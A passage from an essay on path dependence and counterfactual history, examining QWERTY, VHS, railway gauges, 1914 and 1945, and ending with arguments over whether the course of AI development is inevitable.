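David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong choice came mainly from the performance of a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. He reported that its users had long held most of the speed records. He also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the cost of retraining typists on it was recovered within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to the Dvorak layout.

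The Navy study is a poor basis for David's claim. Galbraith and Kay report that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak ran it and wrote it up himself, although he stood to earn licence fees from his patent. The study also compared the Dvorak learners' speeds on the first and last days of training, but used averages of the first four and last four days for the QWERTY group, which would hide some of that group's improvement.

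The Navy then ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury blocked the order. This fits badly with David's view that decentralized decisions kept QWERTY in place, since one central office wanted to switch and another stopped it. In 1956 Earl Strong tested 20 typists for the federal government. Those using Dvorak were less accurate, and he advised against adopting it. A test of 20 typists is too small to detect a slight difference, but it should have detected the gain of 20 to 40% that Apple's advertisements later promised.

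Whether switching layouts is worthwhile depends heavily on how much faster the new one is. Suppose that learning it takes 100 hours. If it makes a typist 40% faster, she saves $1 - 1/1.4 \approx 29\%$ of her typing time and recovers the 100 hours after doing work that would have taken about 350 hours on the old layout. If it makes her only 2% faster, that figure rises to about 5,100 hours. Many people who type for a living would gain from switching for a 40% improvement, but for 2% most people would be sensible to keep the layout they know.

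Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that QWERTY faced real competition. In a passage reproduced in TypeRacer's *Text Details*, they point out that public typing contests offered plenty of chances to show that a rival keyboard was better. The most famous contest took place in Cincinnati in 1888. Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer, won $500 by beating the reigning champion and amazed onlookers by typing without looking at the keys, according to Invention & Technology. Yasuoka (2016), who has corrected several details of the story, writes that the loser, Louis Traub, typed with eight fingers on a Caligraph, while McGurrin used all his fingers on a Remington. The result therefore doesn't show whether McGurrin won because of the keyboard layout, the machine, his typing method or his own skill.

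Contests from that period are still useful evidence because few people had yet learned to touch type, so a much faster rival could have attracted new typists before QWERTY's lead became large. None did, which suggests that QWERTY was not much worse than the other keyboards available in the 1880s. This evidence can't be used to compare QWERTY with Dvorak, which came half a century later.

### Three degrees of path dependence

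In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis then asked what would follow if QWERTY's dominance did depend on early events. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence, according to whether anyone made an avoidable mistake.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. QWERTY would be an example if several layouts were equally good and typists happened to settle on this one. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. This would describe QWERTY if Dvorak were better but typists in the 1890s could not have known about it, and if retraining everyone now would cost more than it saved.

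In third-degree path dependence, people failed to take a better option that was worth its cost, even though somebody knew, or could have known, about it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an error remediable. David's claim that retraining paid for itself in ten days would put QWERTY in this category, because typists and employers would have been passing up an easy gain. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only this third degree is a market failure, since in the other two nobody could have done better with the knowledge and options available.

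They think such errors are rare because somebody can usually profit by correcting them, such as the owner of a better technology, who can subsidize its first users. Dvorak had this incentive while his patent lasted, but he had no way to charge for most of the benefit that typists and their employers would get from a common standard.

Liebowitz and Margolis's definition also makes remediable errors hard to find, because it counts the cost of bringing people together as part of the cost of switching. If millions of typists would all gain from a new layout but the change was too expensive to organize, then under this definition no feasible improvement existed. This is a reasonable test for a government deciding whether to intervene, but it classifies many of the coordination problems that David had in mind as efficient outcomes.

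Supporters of path dependence reply that the idea never required inefficiency. David's 1985 definition requires only that much earlier events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. He invited the criticism by also calling QWERTY the "wrong system", but his definition does not depend on that claim. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that efficiency cannot predict which of several equally good options will win.

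This concession matters more than their attack on Dvorak to the question of whether a rerun would turn out differently. An outcome that does no harm could still easily have been different, like the side of the road people drive on in Arthur's island example. Even if QWERTY is as good as any other layout, typists in another run of history might have learned a different one.

### Would QWERTY win a rerun?

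The economist Neil Kay thinks QWERTY would win again if history were replayed. His argument in the 2013 article *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins* depends on how the typewriter worked rather than on typing speed.

Kay, in *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, explains that the early machine had 44 typebars for 26 letters and various other characters, so some letters had to sit next to each other in the basket. He thinks Sholes looked for pairs of letters that hardly ever occur in English, such as F and V, which could safely be neighbours, and he calls this the infrequency principle. People often say that Sholes instead listed common pairs and separated them, but Kay calculates that this would have worked little better than scattering the letters at random.

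To test it, Kay searched Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, for pairs of letters that would have been neighbours in the basket:

| Layout | Possible clashes | Words per clash |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 10,214 | 14 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 61 |
| QWERTY, 1896 machine | 238 | 609 |
| QWERTY, 1873 version | 146 | 993 |
| Sholes's later design | 59 | 2,458 |

This is strong evidence that QWERTY was deliberately designed. It also contradicts the popular story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. The comparison with Dvorak is less useful, because Dvorak designed his layout for the machines of the 1930s, which printed differently. QWERTY's possible rivals in the 1870s were other layouts that Sholes might have tried.

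Many other layouts would have worked just as well or better. The last row of the table comes from two patents that Sholes filed after selling his rights in QWERTY. Kay combined the machine in one with the keyboard in the other and found only a quarter as many clashes as on the 1896 QWERTY machine. Three further swaps of letters removed the remaining clashes, and he found more than one layout with none. The practical gain would have been small, because QWERTY had already removed nearly 98% of the clashes of the alphabetical layout. Still, Sholes could have stopped at a different layout in 1872 without making his machine noticeably worse. If history were replayed, it seems fairly likely that he would again choose a layout that avoided clashes, but it could easily be one other than QWERTY.

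Kay's own account of what happened next supports David. He writes that QWERTY was moving rapidly towards lock-in by the late 1880s, which left even Sholes little chance of replacing it. In the 1890s Underwood introduced a machine whose typebars struck the front of the paper, so the typist could see the words. Its bars were arranged differently, and Kay says QWERTY caused severe jamming on machines of this kind. Manufacturers kept the layout anyway, even after the machine it suited had been replaced. This is the best evidence in the dispute that QWERTY had become locked in.

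Arthur and Margolis both published comments on Kay's 2013 article. Arthur remarked that QWERTY had become part of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. Margolis, writing with Liebowitz that same year, maintained their broader view that it is hard to find evidence of markets locking themselves into inferior standards. Kay's view is compatible with theirs, but Kay's calculation does not test it, because it shows that QWERTY was good for the machine of 1873. David's complaint was that typists were still using it a century later.

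Sholes's 1878 patent shows the QWERTY keyboard in a drawing but does not claim the layout. Galbraith and Kay think this was deliberate. To patent the layout, Sholes would have had to explain the infrequency principle, and competitors could then have designed their own layouts. By publishing only the drawing, he kept the principle secret and prevented anyone else from patenting QWERTY.

The strategy is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Galbraith and Kay read about 600 letters and other documents from Densmore's papers and found only a few minor references to keyboard design. They interpret this silence as secrecy, though it would look the same if the partners had simply thought the layout less important than the rest of the machine. (Some of the evidence can be read either way. Densmore apparently coined the name "typewriter", which Kay took in 2013 as a reason to think that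 he had suggested putting all its letters in the top row. Galbraith and Kay cite the same fact as a reason to doubt that Remington did this to help its salesmen.)

They also reject path dependence as an explanation for QWERTY's survival today, because anyone can now change a computer's layout in software and hardly anyone does. But David had already argued that changing the machine cost less than retraining the typist, and software doesn't remove the need for retraining. He mentioned that the Apple IIc of the 1980s had a switch for changing to Dvorak, and he doubted that many people would use it.

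Galbraith and Kay make a better argument from the design of QWERTY itself. Typists are usually faster when successive letters fall to different hands, and QWERTY alternates hands in four of the five most common three-letter sequences. None of the ten other arrangements they tried that would also have avoided typebar clashes did better on this measure. But ten is a tiny sample of the possible layouts, and they acknowledge that another standard measure, based on how far the fingers move, slightly favours Dvorak.

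### VHS and Betamax

Liebowitz and Margolis show that the common account of Sony's Betamax as a second QWERTY, in which the better video recorder lost to VHS, is mostly wrong. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its cassette was the size of a paperback book and recorded for one hour. JVC and its parent company Matsushita chose a larger cassette for VHS so that it could record for two hours, long enough for a film. Matsushita had recently failed with a machine that recorded for only 30 minutes.

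Both formats otherwise used much the same technology. Sony had shown JVC and Matsushita the details of Betamax, hoping they would adopt it, and Sony's engineers thought VHS was a copy. VHS's larger cassette recorded for longer at any given tape speed. Manufacturers could also slow the tape to gain recording time, but this worsened the picture, so VHS could always offer a better combination of recording time and picture quality.

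The American company RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game. By then Sony had announced a two-hour Betamax, but Matsushita produced a four-hour VHS machine within six weeks of RCA's request. RCA put it on sale in the summer of 1977 for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines under its own name, cut its price to $996, but VHS was ahead within months and by mid-1979 was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States. Betamax's share of the world market had fallen to 12% by 1983, and a year later every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

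Betamax does not seem to have had a better picture than VHS. Of four reviews in *Consumer Reports*, two rated the VHS picture higher, one rated Betamax's higher, and one found no difference.

Another common explanation is that JVC licensed its format more freely. VHS did attract more partners. Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi joined Matsushita and RCA in backing it, while Sony had Toshiba, Sanyo and Zenith. But Sony had tried to recruit partners from the start, and Liebowitz and Margolis find that the two sides closely matched each other's prices and promotion. They conclude that VHS's longer recording time attracted partners as well as buyers.

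Film rental gave people another reason to own the same format as everyone else, and it probably helped turn VHS's lead into a near monopoly. It is less likely to have caused that lead, which VHS gained within months of going on sale, largely among people who wanted to record television.

VHS also won in Europe and Japan, which Liebowitz and Margolis take as a sign that its victory was no accident. The same companies sold much the same machines in all three places, so these were not independent runs. Still, they make it less likely that a few early buyers in one country determined the outcome. In Arthur's terms, Betamax's early lead never grew large enough to lock in the market.

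A format that could record a film was very likely to win, but JVC's VHS won partly because Sony chose a smaller cassette in 1975. If Sony had chosen a larger one, VHS would have had no obvious advantage, and Sony would have had a two-year head start. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves doubt that staying with Betamax would have done much harm, since it could record for five hours by the early 1980s.

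### Reactors and railway gauges

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design had become locked in after the US Navy chose it for submarines. By the time electricity companies began to order power stations, American manufacturers had more experience with it than with any other design. The alternatives included heavy-water reactors, which Canada had developed, and gas-cooled reactors, which Britain and France had built.

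Cowan later modelled the general problem. As Liebowitz and Margolis describe his model, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its quality. Buyers may therefore settle on an early favourite before anyone has properly tested the others. A planner who considered the benefits to later users might experiment for longer, so Liebowitz and Margolis accept that such an error could in principle be remedied.

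It is hard to show that light-water reactors shut out a better design. Engineers know how they turned out after decades of investment, but nobody knows how good gas-cooled reactors would have become with the same investment. Liebowitz and Margolis make this objection to the claim that electric cars might have beaten petrol cars if manufacturers had persisted with them after 1900. They call such claims impossible to refute, since they depend on what people would have learned if history had gone differently. Reactors are also a doubtful example of small events having large effects. The Navy's decision may have had unexpected consequences, but it was a major choice by a powerful government, and governments elsewhere made many of the later choices too.

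Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, provides the strongest case for lock-in. George Stephenson used roughly the gauge of the mining railways he knew in the north of England, and other engineers copied it. Some later engineers wanted a wider track, including Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who built the Great Western Railway with rails seven feet apart. The economic historian Douglas Puffert has studied how the choice of gauge spread from one line to the next.

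Trains can run from one railway line to another only if both have the same gauge. According to *Path Dependence*, new railways therefore nearly always copied the lines they connected with, even when their engineers would have preferred another gauge. Arthur's model requires this behaviour. Nobody has comparable evidence for video recorders, and most buyers seem to have got the format they wanted.

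Railway gauge also lets us compare several runs of the tape. Spain, Russia, Ireland and India all built most of their main lines with wider tracks than Britain's, although they used similar trains for similar purposes. These differences would be hard to explain if engineering alone determined the best gauge. The cases were not fully independent, since engineers moved between countries, and some governments chose a gauge deliberately. But they show that railways could settle on different standards and keep them for well over a century.

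Lock-in did not always last. In 1886 railways across the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track over about two days so that their trains could run on northern lines. They could do this because a fairly small number of companies controlled the track and could agree on a date, whereas millions of typists could not. The new gauge was close to the one most neighbouring railways already used, so the change is better evidence that being incompatible was a disadvantage than that any particular width was best.

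### What a case has to show

To establish that small events locked in an inferior technology, a historian has to show that an alternative was available, that it was better at the time of the choice, and that small events determined which one was adopted.

| Case | Was an alternative available? | Was it better at the time? | Did small events decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Yes, including the Ideal keyboard | Not shown | Plausibly, through the early link between touch typing and Remington |
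| VHS | Yes, Betamax | No, because it recorded for less time | Mostly not |
| Light-water reactors | Yes, heavy-water and gas-cooled designs | Unknown | Doubtful, since governments made large choices |
| Railway gauges | Yes, wider tracks | Some engineers thought so, but the size of the gain is uncertain | Often, through the first lines in a region |

None of the four cases clearly passes all three tests, which supports Liebowitz and Margolis's doubts about market failure. For a replay, the more important test is whether small events decided the outcome. The railways are a good example of this, even though nobody has shown that their engineers ended up with a bad gauge.

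The missing evidence about QWERTY may be easier to get than the long dispute suggests. Most of the experiments compared it with Dvorak, which did not exist when typists made their choice in the 1890s. A researcher could still compare it with the Ideal keyboard, which did exist then, by teaching one group of beginners to touch type on each layout, using machines of the period. This would test whether typists of the 1890s lost much by choosing QWERTY.

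## Counterfactual history and the minimal-rewrite rule

A typing test could show how much typists lost by learning QWERTY instead of the Ideal keyboard, but not whether a small change in the 1880s would have led them to choose the Ideal keyboard. To answer that, a historian has to work out what would have followed from something that never happened. A claim of the form "if A had happened, B would have followed" is called a counterfactual.

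### Causes imply counterfactuals

Anyone who says an event mattered is also claiming that things would have gone differently without it. If the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War, then without it the war would probably not have broken out when it did. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in 1905 that to find real causes "we construct unreal ones". Historians have to use counterfactuals to study causes because, as the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009) puts it, nobody can rerun the tape of history.

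In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, the political scientist James Fearon (1991) compares counterfactual reasoning with ordinary hypothesis testing. A researcher with many cases can compare those where the supposed cause was present with those where it was absent, but a researcher with few cases often has to imagine the missing ones. Arguments about which cause mattered more then depend on which imagined case is more plausible.

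Not every causal claim implies that the outcome would have been different without the cause. A lit match may be enough to burn down a barn, but without the match, lightning might have burned it down anyway. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, explains that the implication is clearest for necessary causes, without which the outcome would not have happened.

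The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games, and the criticism fits many of them. *Altered Pasts reviewed by Cass R. Sunstein* mentions Winston Churchill's essay in a 1931 anthology, "If Lee Had Not Won the Battle of Gettysburg". Churchill writes as if the South had won the battle, and follows the consequences until Europe avoids war in 1914. Even if each of ten steps in such a story had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story would have only about an 11% chance of being right ($0.8^{10}$). Without rules about what may change or what may follow, another author could just as easily start from Gettysburg and end with an earlier world war.

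### Six criteria

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin tried to supply such rules. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for a good counterfactual:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Clarity | The author states exactly what changes and what follows |
| Cotenability | The further assumptions that link the two are consistent with the change and with one another |
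| Historical consistency | The change alters as few established facts as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule) |
| Theoretical consistency | The predicted result fits well-established theories |
| Statistical consistency | It also fits well-established statistical patterns |
| Projectability | The generalization behind it makes predictions that researchers can test on real cases |

Levy thinks the statistical criterion is too strict for political history. We could not determine statistically whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq if he had been president in 2003, but his beliefs and those of his likely advisers are evidence. Levy also wants historians to keep the predictions short-range, look for later events that might undo the change, and test each counterfactual against a rival one.

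### Few changes, late and nearly real

The minimal-rewrite rule serves the same purpose as a control group. If only one thing differs between the real and imagined histories, any difference in the outcome must come from it. Changing only one thing is never quite possible, because a different president also brings different advisers and a different relationship with Congress. But a few hundred more votes for Gore in Florida would have changed the president without first changing the American economy or the Iraqi government.

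Late changes are better because they have less time to affect anything else before the event the historian wants to explain. Suppose someone claims that a democratic Soviet Union would have prevented the Cold War. Whatever made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed so much of its earlier history that nobody could say whether democracy itself kept the peace.

The best rewrites are also ones that nearly happened. Levy adds that a rewrite is even better if the real event was unlikely beforehand. His example is the Battle of Salamis in 480 BCE, where the Greeks defeated a much larger Persian force.

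Decisions are harder to judge. The historian Niall Ferguson allows only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. Levy finds this too restrictive, because people don't record everything and some records disappear. He thinks it matters why leaders passed over an option. If they did so because a message failed to arrive, having it arrive is a small rewrite. If they rejected the option because they couldn't afford it, the historian would have to change their finances too.

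### What else has to change

Cotenability is easy to violate without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and suggested that people might have developed the motor car earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. Levy notes that laws, financial regulations or political pressure might have blocked railways but not cars, but that would be a different counterfactual from simply removing railways.

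Later events can also push history back towards its old course. Lebow calls these second-order counterfactuals. In 1965 the United States escalated the Vietnam War after an attack on its base at Pleiku, and some people treat the attack as an important cause. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, disagreed: "Pleikus are like streetcars". He meant that without this attack, another would soon have prompted the escalation. The Americans might also have provoked another attack themselves, rather than relying on chance.

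### A wrong turn in Sarajevo

On the morning of 28 June 1914, a conspirator threw a bomb at Franz Ferdinand's car in Sarajevo and wounded people in the car behind. The archduke went on to the town hall and then set out to visit the wounded. Officials had changed the route, but nobody told the driver, who followed the original route and turned off the main road. When the governor shouted at him, he stopped the car close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife.

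Having Franz Ferdinand's driver keep going straight may be the best minimal rewrite. It changes one fact, minutes before the murder, and Levy thinks the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed. He also points out that different failures would have had different consequences. If the driver had gone straight, the bomb would already have exploded, and Austria would still have had a grievance against Serbia, though a much weaker one than the murder of its heir. If the conspirators had stayed at home, Austria would not have had that weaker grievance either.

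The archduke's survival also changes Austrian politics. He had been one of the strongest opponents of war with Serbia among the empire's leaders, so his murder gave Vienna a reason for war and also removed an obstacle to it. The assumptions that he lives and that Vienna behaves as it did in July 1914 are therefore not cotenable.

Lebow concludes that the war would almost certainly not have occurred without the assassination. He argues that by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to abandon its plan for a quick attack on France and adopt a more defensive strategy, making any later crisis less dangerous. Levy replies that German leaders could foresee this. Many already wanted to fight Russia before it became too strong, and that motive would have grown every year until 1917.

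A simple model shows where they disagree. If serious crises happen at an average rate of $r$ a year, and each has a probability $q$ of starting a general war, the probability of war within $T$ years is

$$1 - e^{-rqT}.$$

With a crisis every two years and a 20% chance of war in each, the probability of war is 26% over three years and 63% over ten. Lebow's argument implies that the danger would have fallen after about three years. Levy's implies that $q$, the chance of war in each crisis, would have risen during those years. If it were 50%, the probability of war over three years would be 53%. Germany might also have created a crisis, which would raise $r$, the frequency of crises. Nobody knows the real values, but Europe had got through several crises in the previous decade without a general war, so Levy's "in all likelihood" seems too confident, as does Lebow's "almost certainly" if it covers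 the years after 1914.

The historian Paul Schroeder asked what it would have taken to avoid the war and concluded that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult. His argument concerns a great European war of some kind, whereas much smaller changes could have prevented the particular war that began in August 1914. If war had begun in 1917 instead, Russia might have been stronger, and there would be little reason to expect the Russian Revolution to follow in the same way.

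### No bomb in August 1945

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, then dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. Some details could very easily have turned out differently. Kokura was the main target of the second attack, and the crew went on to Nagasaki because they couldn't see Kokura clearly enough. In *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) writes that part of a historian's job is to understand such luck along with the choices people faced.

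It would also have taken little to delay the bomb until winter. Roosevelt had approved some research in 1939 and a larger programme in late 1941, but only in mid-1942 did he bring in the army to build a full production system. Several other countries had research programmes, but none took this step during the war. If Roosevelt had brought in the army six months later, or the factories had had slightly worse problems, the bomb would probably not have been ready by August 1945.

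A delay like this passes the minimal-rewrite rule, but it affects other events that summer. Truman knew the test had succeeded when he issued his demand for Japan's surrender in late July. Without a successful test, he might have worded the demand differently or wanted Stalin's name on it. The counterfactual should still include the Soviet attack on Japanese forces, because Stalin had promised in February to join the war within about three months of Germany's defeat, and he would have had good reasons to do so with or without an American bomb.

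Historians disagree about what Japan would have done if the atomic bombs had been delayed. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before the invasion planned for 1 November, even without the bombs or the Soviet attack. Barton Bernstein later argued that the Survey's own interviews with Japanese leaders did not justify such confidence. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to bring about the surrender, an idea that Ernest May had suggested in 1955. Sadao Asada thinks the shock of the bombs was decisive. Because the Soviet attack began on the same day as the bombing of Nagasaki, historians can't use the timing of the surrender to separate their effects. A delay probably wouldn't have changed the surrender much if Hasegawa is right, but if Asada is right, the war might have continued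 for months, with many more deaths from fighting, bombing and hunger.

Genealogies of Modernity's *Hiroshima and Nuclear Counterfactuals* (2021) argues that judging the bombing morally also requires comparing it with plausible alternatives. That comparison has to include those later deaths, though their number is as uncertain as the date of the surrender.

Somebody would probably have built nuclear weapons eventually, but their date and first use look easy to change. The physics was hard to miss once fission was known, as the six separate discoveries of the reactor formula suggest. The bombs that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 and Britain tested in 1952 were not independent inventions, because everyone knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and Soviet scientists also copied the Nagasaki design with help from spies. Without the war, governments might have taken much longer to pay for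 such an expensive and uncertain project.

Scenarios in which the atomic bomb arrives much later soon break the minimal-rewrite rule. Asking whether governments could have agreed on international control if nobody had built a bomb until after Stalin's death in 1953 requires guessing at eight years of politics without nuclear weapons. *Nuking Berlin (Again)* (2015) describes a scenario by the historian Steven Shapin in which Churchill drops the first atomic bomb on Berlin in July 1947. The scenario is a good way to make readers think about Britain's wartime research, but it doesn't test how much that research mattered, because Shapin has to keep Germany fighting for two extra years.

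### How experts judge close calls

People are poor judges of how likely past events were. In 1975 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported on students who had estimated the chances of various results of Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the events that happened. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock called Carr's approach to history almost a prescription for this hindsight bias.

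Specialists have another reason to see the past as inevitable. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked to have questions settled were more likely to reject "close-call" scenarios, in which events their theory explained could easily have gone differently. For example, an expert who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably prevents war has a reason to doubt that the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war.

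This correlation does not prove bias, because those experts are right to reject the close call if deterrence is reliable. But it would be circular for them to use the theory to argue that the crisis was safe and then count its peaceful ending as evidence for the theory.

Tetlock and Lebow found an error in the opposite direction in their experiments. They asked experts on the missile crisis to judge how likely violent endings had been at various times. Some experts treated all violent endings as one category, while others first divided them into specific kinds, such as conventional and nuclear war. Those who divided them gave higher probabilities. To use invented numbers, an expert might give war a 15% chance and peace 85%. Asked separately about four kinds of war, the same expert might say 10%, 7%, 5% and 3%. These add up to 25%, which brings the total with peace to 110%.

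A total above 100% shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The expert may have overlooked some kinds of war at first, or found each one too convincing once it came to mind. So the feeling that an outcome was inevitable, or that it was a close call, isn't good evidence by itself. Detailed stories are especially misleading, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to be true. Historians can at least estimate the chances of both the real outcome and its alternatives, and check that they add up to 100%.

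### Richard Evans's objections

The historian Richard Evans attacked counterfactual history as a whole in *Altered Pasts* (2013). He found wishful thinking throughout it, as when British conservatives imagine their country could have kept its empire by staying out of a war with Germany. He also objected that writers who insist history is open tend to change one event and then describe the consequences as if they were certain. Levy, who defends counterfactuals, makes the same complaint.

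Levy's criteria address much of this criticism because they rule out any scenario that depends on a long chain of guesses, whatever its author's politics. Levy also replies that Evans defines a counterfactual as a change that leads to a different outcome, which leaves out studies that find no difference. In one such study, the political scientist Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the errors of the intelligence services, and concluded that a President Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too. Other scholars dispute this conclusion.

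Evans's criticism still partly applies to careful work. Levy and Lebow apply similar rules to 1914 and reach opposite conclusions. The rules can show that a counterfactual is bad, but when two counterfactuals pass, the choice between them depends on disputed theories of politics.

### Does the rule favour accidents?

Small changes to history usually involve an individual or an accident. A bullet can miss or a few voters can change their minds, but a country's class structure can't change overnight. A historian who makes only minimal rewrites will therefore test many more accidents than structural causes. Suppose that removing either the assassination or the rivalry between the great powers would have prevented the war of 1914. The two causes were then equally necessary, but the rule permits the historian to remove only the assassination.

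The preference for events that nearly went differently adds to the problem. If historians choose the luckiest victories and the closest elections, their starting points will look fragile because historians chose them for being fragile, but the outcomes may not have been. As Levy says, a contingent change can lead to the same result, as in Harvey's study of Iraq.

Historians can still test a structural cause indirectly by keeping the rivalry in place and removing one possible trigger after another. If some form of war follows nearly every time, that is evidence that the rivalry was a cause. Comparing real cases is better where they exist. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, assuming that success is largely luck. They found that successful attempts affected later political institutions and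 wars, which supports the view that individuals matter. This evidence doesn't depend on imagination, but it is an average over many countries and can't show what would have happened if the Sarajevo assassination had failed.

The preference for short-range predictions creates a bias in the other direction. Some differences take a long time to matter, as with Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria, so a historian who follows a change for only a few months may miss its most important effects. Fearon accepts the short range because even a simple system with fixed rules can be regular in the short run and unpredictable in the long run. This keeps historians from making claims they can't support, but an outcome that survives a short-range test may still be fragile over a century.

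### Teaching the genetics that lost

Gregory Radick, a historian of science at the University of Leeds, found a way to gather new evidence about how the science of heredity might have developed differently. In the early 1900s William Bateson and his allies built that science around Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, in which simple factors determined whether a pea was round or wrinkled, green or yellow. The biologist W. F. R. Weldon objected that real peas don't fall into neat categories and that the effect of an inherited factor depends on its surroundings, including other factors. Weldon died of pneumonia in 1906, aged 46, before finishing his book on inheritance.

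A world in which Weldon recovers is a good minimal rewrite. Radick thinks genetics might then have given much more attention to development and environment, and people might have been less inclined to believe that genes alone determine what they are like. To test the second part, he and Annie Jamieson created an introductory genetics course based on Weldon's emphasis and compared its students with those on a standard course that began with Mendel. In 2017 they reported that belief in genetic determinism fell, on average, among the Weldonian students and did not change among the others.

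Jamieson and Radick called the study exploratory, and their students learned a version of Weldon's ideas that drew on a century of later biology. The study suggests that a different emphasis in teaching can change what students believe, but it doesn't show whether Weldon would have won the argument if he had lived longer. Three botanists had independently drawn attention to Mendel's rules in 1900, and the rules were useful to breeders, so a longer-lived Weldon might only have delayed the victory of Mendelian genetics.

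## Is the course of AI development robust or fragile?

The argument over Mendel ended long ago, and historians know who won it. AI development is unfinished, and people often run several of its outcomes together. Each needs its own standard for a match:

| Outcome | What would count as the same result in a replay |
|---|---|
| Whether it happens | Somebody builds general systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do |
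| Timing | They do so within about five years of the date in our history |
| Technical route | They use large neural networks trained mostly on text |
| Leaders | The same companies and countries are ahead |
| Safety practices and laws | Developers take similar precautions under similar laws |

The five-year figure is arbitrary, but a claim about timing needs some figure. Robustness also depends on the size of the perturbation. An outcome that would survive any small change, such as the removal of a single researcher or a year's delay to a paper, can still be fragile under a large one, such as a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips or a treaty under which the main governments stopped the training of larger models.

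### The case that the future is already written

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They expect machines to eventually replace human workers altogether. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay closes with an invitation to apply for jobs there. This gives them a commercial reason to call automation inevitable, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

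They begin with multiples, which are inventions that two or more people make separately at about the same time. For example, Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Like the reactor formula, the jet engine didn't need one particular inventor, but both men had learned the same science.

Their main evidence about the timing of AI is a single estimate, based on the revenue of the chip company Nvidia, that the computing power needed to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This is Foote's waiting-time test applied to AI, and two years is a very short wait. But as with Foote's whales, the result depends on when conditions became favourable. A less efficient training method would have needed more computing power, so the opportunity would have come later.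 Companies had also bought many of Nvidia's chips because earlier neural networks had worked well. The short wait suggests that laboratories quickly use whatever computing power they can get, but it doesn't show that they would have had as much by 2020 in every replay.

Barnett and his co-founders also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and tax officials when they met in 1519. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people in ancient Mexico made wheeled toys but never built carts. He doesn't think a lack of draught animals explains this, since people can push a wheelbarrow. He has a point about timing. Europe had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages, so a useful device can go unbuilt long after its parts are familiar. This is only weak evidence against the claim that such devices appear eventually,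 but Drago objects that if every absence counts as a delay, no evidence could ever refute that claim. Specifying a date would avoid this problem. The date matters a great deal for AI, because a delay of 300 years would be consistent with "eventually" but would change the lives of everyone now living.

The argument from competition is more important to the essay than either of these. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can restrict a technology like nuclear power, which has good substitutes, but think they can't give up one like nuclear weapons, which offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They explain the apparent exception of human cloning by arguing that it would take decades to benefit any country that adopted it, and that it became feasible only about one generation ago.

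Drago again calls this unfalsifiable, because whenever people give up a technology, its defenders can say that its advantage was never decisive. The complaint is fair unless somebody estimates the advantage beforehand. The essay's historical cases don't help much, because most are about the spread of things that already existed. Catholic monarchs failed to contain the effects of the printing press, British machine designs leaked abroad despite an export ban, and American controls on encryption software collapsed in the 1990s. Barnett and his co-founders also chose mainly restrictions that failed, so we can't tell from their examples how often restrictions succeed.

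The essay concedes more about timing than its title suggests. It describes the only real choice as whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it, and if people can hasten it, the date is not fixed. Drago thinks that people who believed in an inevitable outcome wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This doesn't follow, since someone can work to speed up what they consider certain. (Drago has a commercial interest too. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that would each serve one person.)

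### How competition selects adopters

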